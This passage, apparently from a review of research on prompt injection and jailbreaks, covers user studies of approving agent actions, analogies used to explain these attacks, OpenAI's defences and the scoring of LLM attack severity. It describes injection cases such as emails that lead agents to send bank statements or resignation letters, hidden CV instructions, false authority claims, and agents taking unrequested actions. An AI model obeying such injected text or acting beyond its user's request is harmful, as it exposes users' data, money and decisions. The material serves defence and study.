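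The sample as a whole was also unusually familiar with technology. About 39% worked in IT or technical jobs, 89% had a degree and half used AI every day. The participants considered the tasks realistic, but they were working with invented patients and other people's money. People might look more closely when checking their own bank transfer and less closely when working through a hundred routine emails at their job.

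### Following bad advice

People can doubt an assistant's advice and still follow it. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 people in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They told participants that they were evaluating a new security chatbot and asked them to use it to set up a Windows computer. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks and then, without warning, bad advice for two, such as using a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once.

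Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some and three followed none. The participants most often rejected bad advice about encryption and screen locks, because it conflicted with what they knew. They generally accepted the bad advice about antivirus software, because it matched their belief that two programs protect better than one.

The task descriptions asked people to set up the computer using the chatbot's advice, and they had no internet access to check it. As the paper's title suggests, some may have followed the advice because the experiment told them to, without trusting the chatbot. The bad advice also always came last, so the study cannot show whether the three good answers made people less careful. Lit and colleagues retrained the chatbot to give bad advice, which is a different attack from prompt injection, but the user would see much the same thing.

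In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers to questions in fields such as medicine, business, law and mathematics. Correct answers came with honest explanations, and wrong answers came with explanations designed to mislead. People reported trusting both almost equally. The misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone.

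Younger and less educated participants were more susceptible in this study. In HAT-Lab, participants under 35 noticed more than older ones, and those with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less than the others. The results may conflict because this study measured trust in a wrong answer, while HAT-Lab measured suspicion of an agent. But neither age nor education reliably predicts who will fall for a compromised assistant.

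### Asking a person to approve

Many companies deal with the danger by making their agents ask for permission before important actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied permission requests that can look like a normal part of the task but are unsafe, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look correct, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

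The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, six harmless and six unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
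| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This study is more informative than HAT-Lab because it included harmless requests. People could have avoided every unsafe action by refusing everything, but those with the fullest screens still approved most harmless requests. They were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but they spent about twice as long on each decision. It is less certain that adding the summary to the log helped, because the difference between the groups with and without it was small enough to be due to chance.

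In an experiment where half of all requests were unsafe and participants' only job was to judge them, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best approval screen. The error rate could well be higher outside the laboratory, where attacks are much rarer and people become used to clicking "approve".

People may also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The study involved no attacker, but an injected action would reach the user through the same kind of permission request.

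One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. A second left the decisions to an automatic reviewer. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The share of unwanted activity blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than with approval of each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then often agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133.

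Watching an agent work can help people avoid manipulation, but they may then pay less attention to everything else. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants faced 16 manipulative website designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and confusing questions. They did some tasks themselves and supervised recordings of an agent doing others. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved results in 14 of the 16 cases. In their table, however, people avoided the manipulation more often in ten cases and less often in two, and in the other four they already avoided it 100% of the time without the agent.

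Much of the improvement came from participants stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which protected them even if they had not recognised the trick. But they noticed fewer manipulative designs when supervising the agent than when working alone, and several looked only at the product or page it had chosen. The study is only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because the tricks were aimed at human users and participants were pausing a recording, which is easier than interrupting a live agent.

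More information about an agent's work does not always help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors even when they had a list and summary of the agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that its prominent green ticks contributed.

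*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers, separately measures how carefully participants think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed the fault. Participants also worked on tasks with no fault, so the researchers could distinguish detection from general suspicion. HAT-Lab lacked this comparison.

### Whether experience teaches people

Li and colleagues argue that experiencing a simulated attack teaches people more than abstract warnings do, and they propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator" in which users can make mistakes safely. Their main evidence is that more than 90% of the people in the reminder and alert groups who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future.

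This figure measures intentions that people stated at the end of a study whose purpose had become fairly obvious. Nobody tested whether they behaved differently a week later. The people who noticed attacks also started with less trust in AI and were more likely to have had bad experiences with it, so they may have been more receptive to the lesson. In the introduction, Li and colleagues attribute the increased caution to "deceived users", but the result they report is strongest for people who noticed the deception.

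The study also did not compare experience with instruction, because every participant met simulated attacks and received some kind of warning. A fair test would randomly assign people to a simulation, a written lesson or nothing, and later give them a mixture of harmless tasks and unfamiliar attacks. None of the studies described here did this. HAT-Lab participants received a full explanation of the attacks afterwards, which may have taught them something, but the researchers did not measure its effect.

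People seem to learn little from an attack if nobody points it out. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 39 Americans to complete tasks on altered websites, using an invented person's details. One alteration was a privacy policy containing malicious instructions for AI agents and false reasons for collecting sensitive data. All but one participant accepted it. They did the tasks themselves, without an agent, and agreed to the policy much as people often agree to policies they have not read. Before and after each task, they rated their willingness to let an AI agent do it, and their answers barely changed. They had neither used an agent nor learned that the page contained an attack, so they had little reason to change their answers.

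Fan and colleagues found that people's trust gradually fell as they repeatedly detected misleading explanations, but recovered after a run of honest ones. Most everyday use of AI involves no attack and would provide many such runs, so even a successful lesson in caution may fade.

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to jailbreak GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, by getting it to write a believable fake news story. They recruited participants through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT, 90% were 35 or younger, and half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking as low. Many succeeded, including people with little experience.

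Afterwards the researchers invited the participants to write down their thoughts. In these comments, 33 people (36%) were astonished that a chatbot that seemed secure could be manipulated into harmful behaviour. Eight (9%) said they trusted it less, and 53 (58%) considered stronger security measures and regulation urgent.

The comments were open-ended, so some participants may have lost trust without mentioning it, which makes eight a minimum. Yu and colleagues did not measure opinions beforehand and had no comparison group that only read about jailbreaks. Their participants had also volunteered for a study that presented jailbreaking as a security problem, unlike the users in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried to get past a refusal out of curiosity or for fun. People attempting the same task with a model from late 2026 might fail more often and feel reassured.

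The gap between the 53 participants who wanted urgent action and the eight who reported less trust may also reflect who is harmed. A fake news story harms the people who believe it, so a participant could, without contradiction, want stricter rules and still trust the chatbot with their own work. People might react differently after watching an agent send their private email to a stranger, but Yu and colleagues did not study prompt injection.

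## The analogies used to explain prompt injection and jailbreaks

Few people will ever see an attack on an AI system, so most of what they learn about jailbreaks and prompt injection comes from explanations. Specialists usually explain these flaws by comparing them with something older, such as a database attack, a phishing email or an unlocked phone. People who accept such a comparison may assume that the new problem has the same victims and the same solution as the old one. We can check these assumptions against how the systems work.

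### SQL injection

SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a website asks for a username to find the right account. Carelessly written software takes the start of a command, adds whatever the visitor typed, and sends the result to the database. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to read, change or delete every customer's records.

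Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with a gap where the name should go, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats that text as a name to search for, even if it is a valid command.

When Willison coined the term "prompt injection", he hoped it could be fixed the same way as SQL injection. He wanted GPT-3 to accept instructions and data as separate inputs and treat them differently. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already had separate fields for instructions and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered separate inputs extremely difficult, if not impossible,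 to build on existing LLMs.

David C wrote his NCSC post because security professionals kept suggesting to him that they already understood prompt injection. Many had worked in web security and assumed that it was conceptually similar to SQL injection. He argues that the resemblance is superficial. A database engine executes instructions and stores or looks up data, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. An LLM has no such distinction, so developers who train it to favour instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for injections are adding a boundary that the technology lacks.

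David C calls the comparison dangerous because a developer who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may think that a filter or commercial product provides it, and then connect the model to systems where a single failure would be disastrous. He advises against relying on filters that block known phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword an instruction, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

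Willison (2025) uses SQL injection to answer the common objection that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having because no security fix is perfect. He replies that parameterised queries do protect him completely against SQL injection. A 99% defence is much weaker than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

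Real attackers also learn from their failures. Willison describes an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. AI companies have strengthened their models since then, but a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is still poor evidence of safety.

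The comparison with SQL injection is sound in that both flaws arise when software joins text from a trusted source to text from an untrusted one, and both let an outsider issue commands. David C uses the history of SQL injection as a warning. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted better tools, and the attack is now rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build LLMs into most of their software. However, SQL attacks subsided because developers had a fix to adopt, so the comparison gives no reason to expect prompt injection to fade without one.

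### The confused deputy

David C prefers to describe prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its user, who can get it to misuse that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and choose a file for its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Tymshare stored its billing records in the same directory. One customer, who had no right to access the billing file, named it as the file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

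Hardy explains that the compiler had permissions from two sources and could not keep them apart. It should have used the company's permission for the statistics and the customer's for the notes. Making it reject certain file names would not have solved the problem, because somebody would have had to update the list whenever the company created another sensitive file. A list of banned phrases for an LLM has much the same weakness. Hardy's solution was to give programs "capabilities", each of which identifies one file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for their own file, so the compiler could not use the company's permission by mistake.

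Similarly, an AI agent with access to email has its user's authority to read and send messages, but it also processes text from strangers who have no such authority. Programmers can fix a classic confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently" open to confusion, so they can only make an attack less likely and limit the damage.

This comparison draws attention to an agent's permissions. David C tells developers to assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore recommends fixed limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. One rule, which he credits to an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading email from strangers could then use only the tools that a company would let a stranger use.

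Willison has tried for years to explain the risk to developers and has had most success with what he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal private data from a system that has access to the data, processes untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. In October 2025 Meta published a similar "Rule of Two", which also covers agents that can change things. Willison liked it, but Meta's diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it processed untrusted text and could change things but had no access to private data. He pointed out that such an agent could still do harm, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

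The confused deputy analogy does not cover every prompt injection. In Hardy's story, the harm came from a forbidden action that better permissions would have prevented. But when hidden instructions in a CV lead a recruiter's LLM to give it a high score, the harm is the score, and the LLM is allowed to score CVs. Restricting its access to email or files would not protect the recruiter or the other applicants. The term is also of little use to the public without the story behind it, since "deputy" means something different to most people.

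### Scams and social engineering

Social engineering means getting information or access by manipulating people instead of breaking into machines. Phishing emails are the best-known example. OpenAI made social engineering its main public comparison for prompt injection in *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025), a post that calls prompt injection a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Like phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away sensitive information, prompt injections try to trick AI systems into doing things their users did not ask for. In one example, text in an apartment listing makes the AI recommend the apartment regardless of what the user wants. In another, a user asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, and one of them leads it to send the user's bank statements to a stranger.

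Phishing is familiar, and comparing prompt injection to it correctly conveys that anyone who can get text in front of the assistant can attempt an attack. But a phishing target usually reads the message and has a chance to spot the trick, whereas in prompt injection the AI processes the message and the user suffers the loss, often without seeing the message. The comparison can therefore wrongly suggest that users can protect themselves by watching for suspicious emails, when the agent may be reading those emails for them.

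*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) describes an LLM that OpenAI trained to attack the company's browser agent. One attack it devised was an email that led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user asked it to draft an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent to resist the new attacks, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

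David C had reached almost the same conclusion two weeks earlier, but he reasoned from how LLMs work. OpenAI's post emphasises that attackers will keep adapting, as scammers do, although it also acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. If adaptation were the only problem, a better kind of model might still stop the attacks, but if the cause is the architecture, more training of the same kind of model may reduce the risk without removing it.

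The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the design of language models. Users can learn to avoid scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. The article argues that equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do too.

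Teaching people to avoid scams is harder than it seems. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomised experiment in which researchers sent ten phishing campaigns to 19,500 employees of the university's health system. They found that training, as most large companies now provide it, does little to reduce the risk. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "fraud"* (2026) includes a case from luxury hotels, where attackers used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox and then had fraudulent refunds approved. The security specialist Bruce Schneier comments that "just don't click on links" is bad advice for people whose job is answering strangers' emails, and that blaming the staff is the convenient answer.

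These findings undermine The Decoder's contrast between people and machines but strengthen its complaint about responsibility. If training barely protects employees from messages they read themselves, a company can expect even less from users who are supposed to protect an agent from messages they never see.

The Decoder is also only partly right that the flaw is technical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks contain no hidden command. Their example is an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether this is true. If it ignored every such claim, it would also ignore genuine approvals, and it could still believe a false one even if it separated instructions from data perfectly.

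To test this, they wrote 8,400 professional emails in pairs that differed in a single clause. In one version, the email claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors did about as well as guessing at telling the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising, because the detectors were trained to detect the wording of typical injections and the emails contained none.

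The researchers also tested the emails on a Llama model from Meta, acting as an email assistant for a user who had asked only for a summary. It sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases when the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8% when it did not, so the false claim added only about four percentage points. An automated attacker that kept changing the claims in its emails better demonstrated the effect of deception. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

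From this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the email's claims. An employee who doubted the approval could call the head of department, and a company could similarly connect its agent to a record of approvals. The scam comparison is useful here because organisations already have ways to manage the risk that a convincing liar will deceive their staff.

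### OpenAI's reply and its limits

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) develops this point and is the best answer to The Decoder. It reports that as models became less vulnerable to blunt commands, the most effective real attacks came to resemble social engineering. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like an ordinary message about company business and worked half the time in a test. A filter that scans incoming text for such attacks has to detect a lie, often without the information it needs to do so.

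The post then compares an agent to a human customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to or threaten this worker, and the employer expects some of them to succeed, so it limits how much any one worker can refund and has systems that flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a human would have in a similar job.

The company applies this to ChatGPT by looking for combinations of a "source", a way for an outsider to influence the system, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands, such as sending information to a third party. A mechanism called Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to pass on something it learned in a conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

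This use of the scam comparison leads to nearly the same engineering advice as the confused deputy, and it gives the company most of the work. It answers the charge that OpenAI treats successful attacks as acceptable, because the limits are meant to make a successful attack less harmful. It answers the charge about responsibility less completely, because when Safe Url or an agent asks for confirmation, the decision returns to the user, who may well approve an unsafe request, as many did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

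The comparison with an employee can also make an LLM seem more sensible than it is. OpenAI says it wants people to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison objects that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, and an AI system faces none.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan in Schneier on Security, compares LLMs with a drive-through worker. A customer orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses, because people have instincts about what is normal, learn whom to trust, and are trained by employers to follow procedures. They also pause when something feels wrong, and they can ask the boss. Schneier and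 Raghavan argue that LLMs lack these defences, partly because companies have trained them to give confident answers and please the user, and that they fall for tricks, like flattery or false urgency, that would not fool a child.

They acknowledge that human judgement can fail too, and describe a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, pretended to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. They also admit that nobody knows how much of the weakness comes from how LLMs work and how much from how companies train them.

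OpenAI is more hopeful and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would. Models have improved a great deal since Schneier and Raghavan's essay appeared, so the best ones can probably now resist more than its cash-drawer example suggests. But the two positions are closer in practice than they seem. Schneier and Raghavan recommend that a drive-through AI handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager, and OpenAI proposes the same kind of limit.

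### Phones and prisons

"Jailbreak" is also a metaphor. Before people used the word for chatbots, it could mean a prisoner's escape from jail or the removal of a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) traces the chatbot sense to the phone sense, and in particular to iPhone owners who wanted to add their own apps.

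Comparing a chatbot jailbreak to phone jailbreaking suggests a different victim than comparing it to a prison break. People usually jailbreak phones for purposes such as installing apps from outside the official store or blocking advertisements, according to the security company Kaspersky. The risks Kaspersky lists fall on the phone's owner, who may lose the warranty, miss security updates or make the phone vulnerable to malware. Anyone who thinks of chatbots the same way could reasonably decide that jailbreaking one is the user's own business. A prison break brings to mind a dangerous person at large, which correctly suggests a risk to the public.

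Many early enthusiasts thought of jailbreaking as a game. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, told Metz that getting an answer to a blocked request was like unlocking the next level of a video game. Some of his uses were trivial, such as imitating Ernest Hemingway, which he thought ChatGPT did better when jailbroken. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed people like him in a tradition that goes back to the hobbyists who manipulated telephone networks in the 1950s. She saw mostly playful behaviour, but expected that people could use the same methods in less playful ways.

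The play analogy fits most of the attempts Grosse and Ebert found in their survey, but it fits less well when a user wants help with a weapon, because someone else would be the victim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2023 that he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time.

The LessWrong post *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT* argues that "jailbreaking" wrongly implies a true character locked up behind the polite assistant, which a clever user sets free. According to the post, a model can produce many kinds of text because its training material contained many kinds. Further training makes a careful assistant the usual result, and a jailbreak moves the conversation to a different result that is no more authentic. The post proposes "switching the projection" as a neutral alternative, or "overstepping the guardrails" when the user deliberately looks for danger.

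Commenters disagreed about whether the word "jailbreak" needed replacing. One had always understood it in the phone sense, as overcoming limits a manufacturer set deliberately, and thought it fit perfectly. Another objected that the phone sense makes a researcher who exposes a hostile response seem to have acted improperly, when the researcher has found evidence of a fault in the model. That commenter also pointed out that a jailbreak doesn't change the model. A jailbroken phone stays jailbroken, whereas an ordinary chatbot jailbreak works by changing the conversation.

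Neither image fits prompt injection, though people often call it jailbreaking. Metz's article on jailbreaks also describes Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor who put false details about himself on his web page in white text that visitors could not see. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated one of them. No user had tried to get past any restriction. Riedl had used indirect prompt injection to influence what the chatbot might tell other people, and a reader who thinks of phones would not guess that this could happen to them.

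### What users can do

If prompt injection were like SQL injection, users could only wait for developers to install the fix. The confused deputy analogy suggests that users can protect themselves by giving an agent as little access as possible, and the comparison with scams suggests being suspicious and checking before agreeing to anything.

In its November 2025 post, OpenAI also compares the need for public awareness to the need for awareness of computer viruses in the early 2000s, and watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Willison, answering an earlier version of the virus comparison from OpenAI's security chief, doubts that the average computer user ever learned to avoid viruses. He notes that viruses have been much better contained on phones, where the system tightly restricts what software can do. The car comparison also has a difficulty,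 because a driver can see a lorry ahead, but a person watching an agent may see only a sensible-looking page. When Willison tried ChatGPT's "watch mode", which is meant to pause the agent if the user looks away from a sensitive site, it did not start on either of the two sites he tested, one of them an online bank.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, an undated guidance page with the same title as the November post, condenses the advice to four tips. Users should limit what the agent can access, for example by keeping it logged out of websites while it researches a holiday. They should also read confirmation requests carefully, give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to do whatever their emails require, and keep up with safety advice. According to the page, these steps will not prevent every attack.

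OpenAI gives no figures for how much these tips help. The experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gives a rough idea of how much specific instructions help. With emails that made no false claim of authority, the Llama model replied in 97.3% of cases when the user had authorised replies and in 49.8% when the user had asked only for a summary. The narrower request helped a lot but did not reliably prevent replies. Stronger models would probably do better. Limiting access is the most dependable of the four tips, since an agent that is not logged in to a bank cannot move money from the account.

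ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same principle to a whole account. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February. In June the company began extending it to personal accounts, which include free ones according to Constantin's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (2026). With the mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, and it cannot download files or use agent mode or Deep Research (a tool for long research tasks). On personal accounts the mode also blocks live access to connected services where that access would conflict with its protections. Users can turn it on in the security settings and off for a single chat.

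These limits are fixed rules, so a persuasive email cannot override them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the design because it removes the third part of his lethal trifecta, the route for sending out stolen data. He also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect anybody against a determined attempt to steal data.

OpenAI says most users do not need the mode, which it intends for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. This makes sense if attackers choose their victims individually, but it fits less well with OpenAI's own comparison to phishing. Phishing emails go to millions of ordinary people, and somebody who plants instructions on a popular web page does not need to know who will send an agent there. OpenAI's best defence is that attacks were still uncommon. It wrote in November 2025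 that it had not seen significant adoption of the technique, and in March 2026 that most attempts it knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model refused.

The word "lockdown" could also lead people to expect too much. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains that injections in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. A recruiter who uploaded CVs in Lockdown Mode would have no special protection against a hidden instruction to recommend one of the candidates. The mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and any connected apps that stay enabled still carry some risk.

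For people who leave the mode off, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that connect its products to the internet. It plans to remove each label once it judges the feature safe enough for general use. Such a label avoids the false inferences that come with an analogy, but it does not describe what could go wrong.

| Comparison | Correct inference | False inference |
|---|---|---|
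| SQL injection | Mixing trusted and untrusted text creates the flaw, and the system's builders have to deal with it | Developers can install a complete fix |
| Confused deputy | The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do | An agent with few permissions cannot do harm, even through a bad recommendation |
| Phishing and scams | Attackers will keep adapting, so agents need limits that hold when a trick works | A user who watches for suspicious messages is safe |
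| Human employee | An organisation should limit what any one agent can do and check its important decisions | An LLM has a worker's sense of what is normal, and is accountable in the same way |
| Computer viruses | Content from strangers can turn a person's own software against them | Careful habits are enough to keep most people safe |
| Self-driving car | Somebody should supervise risky actions | The person watching will see the danger in time |
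| Phone jailbreak | A user deliberately gets round limits that the maker set | Only the user is at risk |
| Prison break | The result can endanger other people | A hidden true character escapes and remains free |

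## How severity is scored, tested and disclosed

A security team can't use any of these comparisons to decide how urgently to deal with a particular flaw. For ordinary software, teams rely on scoring systems that turn an assessor's judgements into a number or a priority. AI companies and outside testers also publish attack success rates, and researchers who find a flaw usually report it to the company privately before publishing it. These methods often lead to different conclusions about the same flaw.

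### How the scoring systems work

The industry standard for scoring severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions. Five cover whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether somebody else has to do something (such as open a file), and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The other three cover whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or make the system unusable (availability). A formula turns the answers into a score out of 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists scores below 4 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical.

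DREAD, which Microsoft developed, is simpler. The assessor rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability out of 10, and the average is the score.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. A software supplier considers whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to attackers, how much control it gives them and whether it endangers the public. The result is one of four priorities for writing a fix: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

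### One jailbreak, several scores

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied these three systems and OWASP's own risk rating to 56 published attacks on LLMs. They estimated that scoring the attacks by hand could take months, so they had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) propose scores, reviewed the reasoning themselves, and averaged the scores.

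One jailbreak received DREAD marks of 8 for damage, 9 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 7 for affected users and 6 for discoverability. Its average is 7.6, which is rated High because it is 7 or above.

Each mark is a matter of opinion, and changing one by a point moves the average by 0.2. If an assessor had given damage a 5 instead of an 8, the score would have been 7.0, the lowest High score. A 4 would have made it 6.8, which is Medium. Ratings in the study did differ by three points. For another jailbreak, Llama rated the damage 5 and Perplexity rated it 8, because Perplexity's rating assumed more serious uses. A third jailbreak scored 6.6, or Medium, and three extra points on any one mark would have made it High.

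Some differences in the scores came from mistakes. GPT-4o at first took "discoverability" to mean how much researchers knew about an attack, and it lowered its score from 8 to 5 when Mansour Bahar and Wazan explained that the term means how easy the attack is to find. The other differences reflected real disagreement, which averaging the scores hides.

CVSS looks more objective because assessors choose from fixed answers. Under CVSS the jailbreak that scored 7.6 gets 8.2, which is also High. The averaged answers were that an attacker can use it over a network (worth 0.85 in the formula), that it is not complex (0.77), that it needs no privileges (0.85) and that it needs another person's involvement (0.62). They put the harm at low for confidentiality (0.22), high for integrity (0.56) and none for availability, with damage that spreads beyond the component. The calculation is:

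- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84
- Combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.657
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72
- Score = 1.08 × (2.84 + 4.72) ≈ 8.16, which CVSS rounds up to 8.2

Two of these answers are doubtful. The first is the one on user interaction, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user and nobody else needs to be involved. Changing that answer to "none" raises the score to 9.3, or Critical. In the group of eight jailbreaks that includes this one, the averaged answers were "none" for six and "required" for two. The answer on integrity is also debatable, since GPT-4o initially rated the jailbreaks in this group as affecting only confidentiality. Applying that rating here, with confidentiality left at low, gives 4.7, or Medium. Three defensible sets of answers therefore give the same jailbreak three different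 labels.

### Why LLM attacks fit badly

CVSS assesses harm to data and computers. If a chatbot helps somebody make a weapon, the company may lose no data and the chatbot may keep working perfectly, while the victims are people who never used it. An assessor can record this as a loss of "integrity", because the model did something its makers forbade, but the score doesn't reflect who gets hurt. SSVC takes public safety into account, but it produces a deadline for a fix, and prompt injection has no complete fix.

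The severity of an attack also depends on the system it targets. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated attack techniques from research papers, but the same technique can be harmless in one product and disastrous in another. CVSS has optional "environmental" questions that adjust a score for a particular organisation, but the published figure is usually the base score, which leaves them out.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that the scores varied little across the 56 attacks, and concluded that the questions in existing scoring systems do not distinguish LLM attacks well. In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, most of the rated jailbreaks likewise received the same severity, because they had the same impact and were about as easy to carry out.

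Similar scores are sometimes reasonable, since two tricks that get the same forbidden answer from the same chatbot arguably deserve the same score. Averaging three opinions also pulls scores towards the middle. AI systems may not score as human experts would, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the AI scores with existing human ones for nine ordinary software flaws. The CVSS answers matched completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC answers for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments.

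Severity ratings also depend on the scoring system. *LLM in the Middle* rated the same threats with CVSS and with OWASP's risk rating, and the OWASP ratings were higher in most cases. Six threats were Critical under OWASP and none were under CVSS. Whether a headline calls an AI flaw "critical" may therefore depend on which system the assessor used.

### Scoring systems designed for AI

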